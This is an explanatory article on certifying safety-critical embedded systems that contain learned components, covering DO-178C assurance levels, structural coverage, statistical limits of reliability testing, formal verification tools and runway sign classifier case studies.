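# Certifying embedded systems that contain AI: lessons from conventional certification, decision trees and formal verification

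## What does certifying an embedded system involve, and what changes when part of it is learned?

An embedded system is a computer built into a larger machine to do a fixed job, such as working a train's brakes, controlling the dose from an infusion pump or moving an aircraft's control surfaces. When a fault in that computer could injure people, the manufacturer generally needs approval before anyone may use the machine. Certification is an authority's formal finding, based on documented evidence, that a product meets the safety rules that apply to it. The authority examines plans, designs, test results and the records that connect them, but rarely repeats the manufacturer's work, so most of the labour of certification goes into producing evidence.

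Certification arrangements differ between sectors. Aviation has public regulators, chiefly the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). On the railways, an independent assessor examines the safety case before approval. The arrangements for cars are looser. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from all three industries, explains that nobody certifies individual pieces of car equipment. The complete vehicle model must conform to national and international norms, and manufacturers voluntarily adopt further industrial standards.

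These standards were developed for software that people write by hand. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) describe programming as deductive, because programmers write down the rules that govern the system, and machine learning as inductive, because it derives the rules from examples. A learned component is a part of the system whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data and then fixed before use. Putting one into a certified machine breaks several links in the chain of evidence, which are easiest to identify after following an ordinary function through the chain.

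### From a hazard to an assurance level

Ground spoilers are panels on an aircraft's wing that rise after touchdown. They remove the remaining lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels so that the brakes can work. In an invented and much simplified example, a computer must let the spoilers rise on the ground and lock them down in flight.

Before anyone designs that computer, safety engineers work out what its failure would do to the aircraft, in a step called the functional hazard assessment. If the spoilers stay down on landing, the aircraft needs more runway. If they rise on the approach, it may hit the ground short of the runway. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular for large aeroplanes, sorts such failure conditions into five classes: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no safety effect. A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and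 landing normally counts as catastrophic.

The severity of the worst failure then determines the development assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E that sets how much evidence the component needs. The spoiler lock is level A. The design of the wider system can change the level, as Delseny and colleagues note. For example, adding a second, independent lock might justify a lower level for one or both locks.

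Regulators grade evidence about software because they cannot measure its failure rate on a test rig, as they can for a valve that wears out. A program does not wear out, so it fails only if it contains a mistake that some input triggers. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001) observes that the usual statistical approaches to quality do not apply to software, and that any conclusion about its quality is risky unless someone has tested every possible input. Regulators rely instead on development assurance, which the FAA defines as planned and systematic actions to establish, with adequate confidence, that people have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. An assurance level therefore records how hard people looked for mistakes, not how often the software fails.

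### Requirements, code and tests under DO-178C

Applicants seeking certification of airborne software usually follow DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011 (the European equivalent is ED-12C). The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as an acceptable means of compliance, though not the only one. An applicant who follows DO-178C must satisfy every objective listed for the software's level and produce the records that prove it.

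For the spoiler lock, the chain might begin with a high-level requirement that the computer shall permit the ground spoilers to rise only when the aircraft is on the ground. This doesn't specify how the computer should determine that the aircraft is on the ground, so engineers refine it into a low-level requirement, one detailed enough to code from directly: permit the spoilers if the landing-gear strut is compressed or the wheels are turning faster than a set speed, and otherwise lock them. The programmer turns this into a line or two of code. Traceability is the set of recorded links from each requirement to the code that meets it and the tests that check it, and back again. The backward links matter as much as the forward ones because they reveal code that no requirement calls for.

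Engineers write the tests from the requirements and include abnormal inputs, such as a failed strut sensor. They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure the tests exercised. They need this measurement because a tester who works from requirements does not know what the programmer wrote. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a requirement to set x to twice y, which one programmer may code as 2 × y, another as y + y and a third as y / 0.5. If no test reaches some of the code, the engineers look for a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function. They may not close the gap by writing a test from the code itself, because someone who writes a test that way tends to assume that whatever the code does is correct.

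DO-178C has three grades of structural coverage, and the spoiler lock illustrates how they differ. The program contains the line "if A or B, permit the spoilers", where A means "the strut is compressed" and B means "the wheels are turning fast enough".

Statement coverage means the tests have run every statement at least once. One test achieves it, by setting A true and B false and checking that the program permits the spoilers. That test would also pass if the programmer had forgotten B, or had permitted the spoilers unconditionally.

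Decision coverage also requires each decision to come out both true and false. A second test, with A and B both false, completes it and exposes the unconditional version. Neither test reveals that B is missing, because B is false in both.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show each condition changing the outcome on its own. This takes a third test, with A false and B true. It differs from the both-false test only in B, so comparing the two isolates the effect of B, and a program that omits B now fails.

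For a decision with n conditions, MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination needs 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of Boolean expressions in level A software from five avionics units in 1995. About four in five of the roughly 20,000 expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Trying every combination of 36 inputs at 100 tests a second would take nearly 22 years, while MC/DC may need only 37 tests.

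How much of this an applicant must show depends on the assurance level. Hayhurst and colleagues wrote for the previous edition, DO-178B, whose levels the FAA treats as consistent with those of DO-178C.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | High- and low-level requirements; statements, decisions and MC/DC |
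| B | Hazardous: a large cut in safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | High- and low-level requirements; statements and decisions |
| C | Major: a significant cut in safety margins or rise in workload, possibly injuries | High- and low-level requirements; statements |
| D | Minor: a slight cut in safety margins, well within the crew's ability to handle | High-level requirements |
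| E | No safety effect | No coverage objectives |

Other sectors have comparable scales. Railways and industrial electronics use safety integrity levels (SIL), and the car industry uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), which run from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest.

Teams mostly measure coverage with software tools. Because these tools can be wrong, a tool whose output replaces a human check needs evidence of its own, known as tool qualification. *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study* (Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues, 2007) ran a prototype set of checks on three structural coverage tools and found anomalies in all three.

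### How engineers make a learned component

A learned component involves two separate stages, training and inference. Most certification work covers only supervised learning. To train a model this way, engineers collect examples, label each with the right answer and run an optimisation program that adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. They use a second set of examples to tune the design and hold back a third for the final test. Then they freeze the parameters. The result is called the inference model, and running it on new inputs aboard the machine is called inference.

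The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in 2024, distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in operation, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. Designers can assure a learned system before use, like other equipment, but must assure each retrained version again. They can't do this for a learning system, because new versions arise in service. The FAA considers learning systems a research topic and expects they may need new regulations.

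Once its parameters are frozen, a learned system also gives the same output for the same input, apart from rounding differences between computers. Chance enters earlier, through the sample of data and often through the training procedure. Delseny and colleagues call machine-learning algorithms fundamentally stochastic, while the FAA counts learned systems among fixed and deterministic algorithms, because they are describing different stages.

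A decision tree chooses its output by testing its inputs against a sequence of thresholds. For example, it might test whether the airspeed is below 140 knots and, if so, whether the flap angle is above 20 degrees. Each sequence ends in a leaf, which holds the output. All the inputs that reach the same leaf form a box, called the leaf region, with its edges at the thresholds.

A tree ensemble combines many decision trees by adding their outputs or taking a vote. In a random forest, training builds the trees separately on varied samples of the data. In gradient boosting, training builds each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

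A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. The weights are the parameters that training adjusts. Networks work well on inputs with very many dimensions, such as images, while Delseny and colleagues rate tree ensembles as inefficient on such inputs.

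Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set, whereas a test checks one input at a time. A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property holds, and complete if it can always prove or disprove the property, given enough time. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C that the FAA recognises, already covers the use of formal verification in conventional avionics.

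### Where the chain of evidence breaks

*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of finding a runway in a camera image to show why requirements are the first problem. No one can write down every way a runway may look, in all weathers and lights and through every imperfect sensor. Engineers instead collect images, perhaps millions of them, which partly replace written requirements. A mislabelled image then amounts to a wrong requirement, but one that reviewers cannot find by reading a requirements document. If the collection contains no snow-covered runways at dusk, a requirement is missing. Engineers can still write down the operational design domain, which is the range of conditions and inputs in which the component is meant to work. They then have to show that the data represent that domain well enough, which is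 a statistical question outside the scope of DO-178C.

A neural network also has no separate low-level requirements. There is no text between "find the runway" and the network's weights that a programmer could have worked from. The FAA says that "the lower-level requirements are the learned AI implementation". Engineers can't trace a particular weight to a requirement, because the weights produce the behaviour only jointly. Failure analysis is also harder, since engineers may be unable to list the ways the network could fail.

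This break occurs only between the mathematical description of the network and the function's requirements. Somebody still writes ordinary code to carry out the multiplications and additions. Conventional methods work for that code, and reviewers can trace it up to the mathematical description.

Structural coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but it is no longer useful. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can yield 100% coverage. This is because a typical implementation is a short loop of arithmetic that runs for each neuron in turn and contains hardly any decisions. Even if the programmer writes the neuron's fixed function as a branch, one image will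 usually send some neurons down each side. Three tests were enough to catch a forgotten condition in the spoiler lock, but full coverage of the network after one test doesn't show whether it can find a runway in fog.

Nor do requirements-based tests settle how the model behaves on inputs unlike its data. Statistics gives a partial answer. Write r for the model's error rate over all the inputs it could meet, which nobody can compute, and r̂ for the error rate on the sample in hand. Vidot and colleagues describe guarantees of the form

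Pr( |r − r̂| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error is within a margin ε of the true error. The margin depends on the number of examples, the complexity of the model and how small δ has to be. This bound is useful, but r is an average, so it can be low even if the model makes a dangerous error on one particular approach to one particular airport. The bound also assumes that the inputs in service come from the same source as the sample, so it no longer holds when the aircraft flies in conditions missing from the engineers' data.

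Finally, the model is trained on one computer and runs on another. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers train on powerful machines, with tools and programming languages that may not suit safety-critical equipment, and then run the model on avionics with little memory and computing power. Converting the model for the avionics can change its outputs slightly, in which case the evidence gathered on the training computer comes from a slightly different model than the one used in flight.

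Certifying learned systems may not require a change in the law. The underlying aviation regulations require equipment to perform its intended function without unacceptable hazard, whatever the technology, and both Vidot and colleagues and the FAA expect them to work for learned systems. The difficulty is with the standards applicants use to show compliance. Regulators are developing new guidance to address this, in Europe under the heading of learning assurance (planned activities meant to show that errors in data and training have been found and corrected).

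One proposal for certifying learned components has two parts. The first is to apply the lessons of conventional certification to them as far as possible, including grading evidence by hazard, traceability and tool qualification. The second is to choose the model with the evidence in mind. Where the task allows, engineers should prefer models that people can read and a verifier can prove correct, above all decision trees, whose threshold tests resemble the low-level requirements that a neural network lacks. The two parts are separate. An applicant could follow conventional practice in full and still fly a neural network, and choosing a readable tree would not remove the need for data that represent its operational design domain.

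## Which lessons of conventional certification carry over to learned components?

Conventional certification took its present form largely because engineers found they could not measure the reliability of critical software by running it. They use graded processes, restricted programming languages, proofs and tool qualification to cope with that limit. Whether these methods help with a learned component depends on why they work for hand-written code.

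### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Software does not wear out, but its inputs arrive unpredictably in service, so its failures also come at unpredictable times and can be described by a failure rate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli asked how long engineers would have to run a system to show that this rate is low enough.

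Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). If it has in fact run for t hours without failing, engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made this outcome less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives the highest rate they cannot rule out:

λ = −ln(0.05) / t ≈ 3 / t

| Failure rate to be shown | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one unit | Time on 100 units |
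|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

The bottom row is the usual limit for catastrophic failures in civil transport aircraft. This limit is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. The limit formally excludes software faults. They think this is unreasonable when the rest of the aircraft has to meet a numerical limit, although they accept that nobody knows how to show that complex software meets it.

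They also ask what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. For an observer with no prior opinion who has seen t₀ hours without failure, the chance of a further t hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, this observer should give only even odds on the next 1,000. To expect a million failure-free hours after a thousand-hour test, an observer must, in effect, have expected them beforehand.

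Fixing faults as they appear does not overcome the limit. Engineers tend to find the frequent faults first, so the remaining ones rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging record of one experimental program and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults before it met the aviation target, and that the last would take 340,000 years to appear. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and only another long run can show that it has not. This problem is probably worse for learned components, because the usual repair is to retrain the model, which can change every parameter.

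This arithmetic does not depend on how the software was made, so it also applies to learned components. It also shows how little a test set can establish. Butler and Finelli convert the aviation target into a failure probability for each input. A system that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs in a ten-hour flight. For the chance of a failure during that flight to be at most one in a billion, the probability of failure on each input must be no more than 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

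The same calculation applies, with images in place of hours, to a hypothetical runway detector that gets all of a million test images right. The engineers can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below three in a million. At ten images a second, this still allows about one wrong output every nine hours. An accuracy of 99.9% would mean 36 wrong outputs an hour. To demonstrate an error rate of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per image directly, the engineers would need about 10¹⁵ images. They would also need almost perfect labels, since they cannot measure an error rate lower than the rate of mistakes in the labels.

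One wrong output need not endanger the aircraft, because the designer can require the outputs from several images to agree. But consecutive images of a runway share the same fog and dirty lens, so errors tend to affect several images in a row, and engineers cannot treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities. Similarly, separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

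Functions that run rarely and are quick to test are a partial exception. If a system takes one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that testing at the aviation target would take an expected 1.32 years to produce a failure, compared with more than a million years at ten inputs a second. They set this case aside because such systems are not normally real-time, but it could matter for some learned components. For example, the crew might consult a model only once or twice a flight, and a slower conventional program might be able to compute the correct answers. Engineers could then generate and check test cases automatically, provided that the cases represent the inputs the model will receive in service.

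Standards do not treat statistical testing consistently. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that Part 3 of IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for safety-related electronics and software, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, the strictest level. Yet Part 7 recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. A large, representative test set can be strong evidence for a learned component with a modest reliability target. When a component's failure could be catastrophic, test accuracy cannot show that the model is good enough, though it can still reveal a bad one.

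### Does a good process show a good product?

If testing cannot show whether software is reliable enough to certify, the authority has to look at how the developers worked. DO-178C therefore sets graded objectives and requires reviews of plans, requirements, code and tests. It offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the committee that wrote it had no confidence in the methods then available.

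The obvious objection is that careful people can follow a good process and still produce a bad program. The US National Academies put it bluntly in a study of dependable software: even an organisation with the very best process can produce seriously flawed software. Littlewood and Strigini give the objection a number. Suppose a development method has produced n products, all of which turned out to be as reliable as they needed to be. For an observer who started with no opinion of the method, the probability that the next product will also succeed is

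(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successes out of ten, the formula gives a probability of 11/12 that the next product will succeed, which leaves a one in twelve chance that it falls short. Reducing that chance to one in a thousand takes 998 successes without a failure. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and no one has a convincing measure of resemblance. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether, and how closely, building an automatic landing system resembles building a fly-by-wire control system.

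Very reliable software does exist. US telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. But engineers know about such successes from the operating records of many copies, and a new design has no such records when an authority must decide on it. A good process followed by a long failure-free test justifies only a little more confidence than either alone.

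For learned components, n is close to zero at the higher assurance levels, so the argument from track record has hardly anything to work with. The FAA has a related worry about ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard for machine learning that an international committee drafted. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency was concerned that the draft emphasised the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. It wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the trained model and then show that the deployed system meets them:

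- precision, meaning how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data;
- behaviour, both inside the operational design domain and outside it;
- expected error, a statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions;
- level of confidence, a statistical assessment of how good a calculated output is;
- sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when the input changes slightly;
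- data completeness, meaning whether the data cover the valid range of inputs.

The FAA has good reason to look at the model itself. Reviewers can often tell from a programmer's code whether it does what the design intended, but from a training script they learn only how the parameters were produced, not whether they are right. However, most of the FAA's characteristics are statistics that engineers compute from data, so for a level A function they are subject to the same limit as testing. Sensitivity is the clearest exception, because a proof can sometimes bound it over a whole region of inputs.

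The FAA roadmap also suggests extensive stress testing where engineers cannot list the ways a learned component might fail. But Littlewood and Strigini regard stress testing of software as at best an aid to debugging, not a way to measure dependability, because software has no scale of stress comparable to the load on a beam. A mechanical engineer can load a beam well beyond its working load and infer that it has a margin. For some learned components, engineers can define a scale, such as the amount of noise added to an image. That would give them a margin against noise, but not against a kind of runway missing from the data.

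The best argument for keeping process evidence is that a model can score well on every statistic even when a kind of runway is missing from both the training set and the test set. Someone therefore has to examine how the team chose and collected the data. Grading effort by hazard, reviewing work independently and keeping records all carry over, with data among the things to review. Following the process was never strong evidence that a component is safe, and it is weaker evidence for learned components.

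### Restricting the language and restricting the model

Engineers who write critical software deliberately avoid some features of their programming languages. MISRA C, a set of rules for C that began in the car industry, prohibits functions that call themselves and requests for memory from the standard library while the program runs, unless programmers can justify an exception. Both practices make it hard to work out in advance how much memory the program could need. According to Vidot and colleagues, avionics never adopted polymorphism and dynamic binding. These features let one line of source code run different pieces of program depending on the data, so a reader cannot tell from the line alone which code will run.

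There is a theoretical reason for such restrictions. No tool can decide, for every possible program, whether the program is correct. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) traces this limit to Rice's theorem. A verification tool must therefore rely on human help, fail to confirm some correct programs, or handle only a subset of programs. A coding standard keeps the program inside a subset that tools and reviewers can manage.

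IEC 61508-3 applies a similar idea to whole techniques, which it grades by safety integrity level (SIL). Its 2010 edition lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2, 3 and 4, and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. The entry concerns AI that helps a system forecast and correct faults, so it isn't a general ruling on machine learning and doesn't settle whether a frozen model may perform the system's main function.

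Coding subsets carry over easily to learned components but achieve little there. A programmer can write a neural network's arithmetic loops within MISRA C, but the difficult part is in the weights, which coding rules don't restrict. To get a benefit comparable to what coding subsets bring to conventional software, engineers would have to restrict the class of model, for example by allowing only decision trees.

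Both restrictions limit freedom of expression so that people and tools can analyse the result, but they affect the product differently. A programmer who may not write a recursive function can usually write a loop that does the same job, which takes more work but doesn't change the product's behaviour. A team that has to use a small tree instead of a neural network may get a less accurate product. Delseny and colleagues describe this trade-off for linear models, which compute a weighted sum of the inputs. They rate these models as easy to interpret and mathematically well behaved, but poor on complex problems or problems with many inputs. For trees, they list instability as a drawback. A small change in the training data can produce quite a different tree, so reviewers may have to start again after retraining.

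A rule that restricts the model class would also have to limit the model's size to be useful, because no one could review a decision tree with a million leaves by reading it. A tool could check a size limit as easily as it checks for recursion.

Vidot and colleagues' explanation of why avionics did without polymorphism suggests when a restriction on models would be justified. The benefits of polymorphism did not justify the extra cost of development and validation, and programmers had other ways to write the same functions. By the same reasoning, a small decision tree is the better choice when it performs about as well as a neural network. But if the task is to find a runway in an image, the only alternative to a network may be to leave the function out, and the network's benefits could then justify the extra cost.

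### Proof in place of some tests

Testing and review account for more than half the cost of developing avionics software, according to Urban and Miné. DO-178C and its supplement DO-333 let applicants replace some of this work with formal verification. The method has to be sound, and if a proof is about source code, the applicant must also show that the result still holds for the compiled program.

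Airbus was an early user. Urban and Miné describe tools that work in quite different ways, some already in use at the time and others under consideration.

| Tool | What it establishes | Conventional work it replaces or supplements |
|---|---|---|
| Frama-C | Individual C functions meet their written contracts | Unit tests, which it partly replaces |
| Astrée | The whole program is free of run-time errors, such as arithmetic overflow and invalid memory access | Tests and reviews, which can find such errors but not rule them out |
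| Fluctuat | How accurate the floating-point arithmetic in control libraries is | Numerical checks on sample inputs |
| aiT and StackAnalyzer | Upper limits on running time and on stack memory | Measurements, which give only the worst case that anyone tried |
| CompCert | The compiled program behaves as the source code does | Repeating source-level checks on the compiled program |

Frama-C uses deductive proof. For the spoiler lock, an engineer would write a contract stating that the function returns "permit" exactly when the strut is compressed or the wheel speed is above the threshold. The tool turns the code and the contract into logical conditions, and a solver tries to prove them for every possible input. If the programmer had mistakenly written "at or above" instead of "above", the three tests that achieved MC/DC might still pass, because none of them has to use the exact threshold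 speed, but the proof would fail. In the Airbus work, the solver proved 95% of the conditions automatically and engineers helped with the rest.

Astrée uses abstract interpretation, which follows sets of values through the program instead of single values. If x lies between 0 and 10, then 2x lies between 0 and 20, and the tool can confirm that the result fits in memory without trying each x. This makes the analysis less precise. A simple interval analysis of x − x would give a range from −10 to 10, although the answer is always zero, because it does not track that both terms are the same number. Such overestimates can cause false alarms, but they never hide a real error. Astrée handles programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms.

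The tools also depend on one another. Frama-C assumes that the program contains no invalid pointers or overflows, and CompCert's guarantee holds only if the source code contains no operations that the C standard leaves undefined. Astrée checks for these problems. CompCert then ensures that the properties proved on the source code also hold for the compiled program.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini expected much less from proofs. They thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no problem yet qualified. Part of this judgement is now out of date, because the Airbus tools can prove the absence of run-time errors in very large programs. Their more basic objection still stands. A proof concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description can be wrong. If the specified wheel speed is too low for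 a wet runway, Frama-C will still prove that the code uses it.

How much of this carries over depends on what engineers can state formally. Astrée, aiT and CompCert can in principle work on a learned component's code as on any other C code, and can help to show that it finishes on time and does not crash. As for what the component computes, *No Trust without regulation!* (Terrier, 2023) distinguishes learned components that have a formal specification from those that do not. Control functions often have one, because engineers can write down mathematically what the controller must achieve. Sometimes a simulator can serve as the specification. A verifier can then try to prove that the trained model complies, although the proof may be infeasible because there are too many cases to consider.

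Without a specification, the verifier can still analyse robustness, meaning that a small, bounded change to the input does not change the output in an unwanted way. The engineers have to specify only the input changes, such as a range of brightness. Terrier reports that his institute, the French research organisation CEA List, proved that a system for dealing with anchor line ruptures on offshore drilling platforms complied with its specification in a defined operating domain and was robust to realistic disturbances of its inputs. Robustness alone is a much weaker result, since a model can give the same wrong answer at every level of brightness.

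### Which tools need qualification?

When a proof or an automatic check replaces human work, a fault in the tool can cause a fault in the aircraft. DO-330, the aviation standard for tool qualification, requires more evidence for a tool that could introduce an error into the flying software, such as a compiler, than for one that could only miss an error, such as a coverage analyser. Engineers do not need to qualify a tool if they check its output by other means.

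The principle matters a great deal for formal verification, because an error in a proof may go unnoticed. Littlewood and Strigini note that someone who finds that a proof is wrong still knows nothing about the program, whose failure rate might be very high or very low. Proof assistants, which are programs that help people construct proofs, can reduce the risk of accepting a wrong proof. Urban and Miné explain that these programs check each finished proof with a small trusted core. A mistake in the large, complicated part that searches for proofs does no harm as long as the core works. CompCert's developers used one such proof assistant, Coq.

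Machine learning adds a large new tool, the training software, which produces the model that will fly much as a compiler produces a program. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance requires applicants to identify the training environment, but to qualify it only if they claim credit for it, that is, if they rely on the training process to produce a safe model. This is less strict than the tool's role might suggest. The preferred approach is to rely on the training process as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen inference model. Applicants must also document any conversion of the model between the training computer and the aircraft and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour.

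This follows the ordinary logic of tool qualification. A tool need not be qualified if its output is checked, just as a programmer need not be qualified because other people check the program. But this depends on how good the check is, and for a learned component the check may consist mainly of a test set, with the limits that Butler and Finelli described. That may be enough for a function with a modest reliability target. For a level A function, an applicant who does not qualify the training software needs other strong evidence about the model, such as a proof, and then has to qualify the verifier.

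Other tools in a machine-learning project may need the same scrutiny. The FAA roadmap mentions that engineers can use AI models to label data. If no person reviews those labels, the labelling model has replaced a human check, and its mistakes can enter both the training set and the test set. By the usual principle, the model would need qualification, so the applicant would have to assure one learned component to assure another. The FAA holds companies responsible for the evidence they submit, however they produced it.

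### What is missing is the requirement

Nearly all of these methods start from a requirement. Reviewers compare the code with it, testers derive their cases from it, and a deductive prover needs it written as a contract. Engineers cannot trace a neural network's weights to requirements, which Terrier attributes partly to the lack of a precise statement of the intended function. Conventional methods can still prove that the code computes exactly the function that training produced, but if that function fails to detect runways in fog, the code will too.

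Readable models have this problem too. Terrier expects similar difficulties with symbolic AI, whose systems consist of explicit rules. Each rule has a clear meaning, but the developers often have not specified what the rules should achieve together, or derived each rule by refining requirements step by step. A learned decision tree has much the same problem. If it tests whether the airspeed is below 140 knots, a reviewer can understand the test and ask a pilot whether it makes sense, which no one can do with a single weight in a large network. But the threshold came from the data, and no requirement explains why it is 140 rather than 135.

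Engineers can often write part of a requirement when they cannot write all of it. They may be unable to describe how a runway looks in every condition, but they can require that the detector never report one outside the image. The National Academies recommend separating a system's crucial properties from its desirable ones, and giving more prominence to assumptions about its environment. A crucial property like the one for the detector is definite enough for a verifier to try to prove. For the rest of the component's behaviour, the data set is the fullest statement of what it should do.

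## What happened when existing standards were applied to learned components?

DO-178C requires applicants to check low-level requirements only at levels A, B and C, and a neural network has no low-level requirements. At level D, applicants have to show that the software meets its high-level requirements, but not how. Engineers who wanted to fit neural networks into the existing rules therefore started at level D.

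### A workflow for level D

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) compares the DO-178C objectives with what engineers can show for a network trained before use and then frozen. It proposes treating training as part of designing the wider system, before software development begins. The software team then receives the finished network as a design model, a mathematical description precise enough to code from. DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development, already describes a similar arrangement for conventional models.

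Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a neural network can meet every level D objective if the written requirements that guided its training count as the high-level requirements and the network itself counts as the low-level requirements. Nobody can trace the network's weights to the written requirements, but level D requires neither this tracing nor structural coverage. The applicant still has to write the high-level requirements, test each of them and keep the plans and records that any airborne software needs.

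This conclusion depends heavily on how the applicant classifies the weights. DO-178C recognises parameter data items, which are files, such as configuration tables, that change a program's behaviour without changing its code. A file of weights seems to fit that description, but even level D requires the applicant to show that such a file is correct and complete, which means verifying all the behaviour that results from it. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network, so they don't classify the weights as parameter data. If the same weights can pass or fail depending on their classification, a pass at level D is weak evidence about the network. Such a pass is acceptable mainly because the crew can easily cope when the network is wrong.

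### Reading runway signs at level D

The same researchers, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, tried out the workflow on a hypothetical product in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*. The product is a runway sign classifier, which looks for airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera while the aircraft taxis. A compact object-detection network called YOLOv2 draws a box around each sign and classifies it as a mandatory instruction (red) or as information (yellow). Ordinary text-recognition software then reads the sign.

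They considered three uses for this network. If it only reads signs aloud to the pilot, who can also see them, it is level D. If it warns the pilot about a "do not enter" sign and brakes if the pilot doesn't react, it is level C. If it helps to steer an aircraft with no pilot, it is level B or A, depending on the type of aircraft. The network is the same each time, so the assurance level depends on its use, not on the difficulty of the task or the quality of the model.

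For the level D version, the researchers found no public collection of airport sign images, so they generated their own with the flight simulator FlightGear. The final set had 500 labelled images from four airports in different weather and at different times of day, and they kept 30% for testing. They treated the training images as requirements for the network and reviewed them for accuracy, consistency and agreement with the written requirements. They also labelled about 50 real frames from sources such as cockpit videos on YouTube.

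One written requirement was an average detection precision above 95%. Dmitriev and colleagues define this as the number of correct detections divided by the number of signs present, so it counts missed signs but not false alarms. The test set is also small. If each image is treated as one trial, a perfect score on 150 simulated images would rule out miss rates above 2% with 95% confidence, which would be enough for this requirement. A perfect score on 50 real frames would rule out only miss rates above 6%, and even that assumes the frames are independent, which frames from the same video are not. The researchers later used real frames for further training, so those frames can no longer be used to test the network.

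### Two networks and a monitor at level C

The level C version has to meet the objectives for low-level requirements. *Runway Sign Classifier*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, addresses this by adding a second network and a safety monitor that compares the two.

The researchers made the networks as different as they could. The first was the YOLOv2 network from the earlier study, built in MATLAB and trained on FlightGear images. The second was a Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions that may contain a sign and then classifies them. A different person built it in Python and trained it on images from another simulator, X-Plane. The requirements also call for different computer hardware and separate verification teams.

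The monitor passes on the first network's answer only if both networks report the same kind of sign in roughly the same place. To compare the locations, it divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and requires a result of at least 0.32. Two boxes of equal size meet this threshold if they share about half their area. The researchers chose 0.32 to keep the output available more than 95% of the time, and did not derive it from a limit on undetected errors.

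Aviation practice sometimes allows lower levels for independent, redundant parts, as with the second spoiler lock in the earlier example. On this basis, the researchers assign level D to each network and level C to the system. Of 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D, they count 14 as met directly, four as met by testing the networks but not the finished program on its target computer, and five as justified by the architecture.

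| What level C asks for | What the researchers offered |
|---|---|
| Low-level requirements | The trained networks |
| Evidence that they are accurate and comply with the high-level requirements | Tests of the networks on images |
| Evidence that those tests are correct | A check that the test images cover the written data requirements, and peer review |
| Evidence that the compiled program complies with the low-level requirements | Tests of the networks only |
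| Links from low-level to high-level requirements | Two different networks and a monitor |
| A list of any low-level requirements that the design added, for the safety engineers | Two different networks and a monitor |
| Tests that cover every low-level requirement and every statement of code | Two different networks and a monitor |

The last three rows contain four objectives. The researchers also count a fifth, which concerns how data and control pass between parts of the software. They write in their detailed analysis that conventional methods could meet it, but they did not try this. As they read it, EASA's guidance on machine learning has no counterpart to any of the other four.

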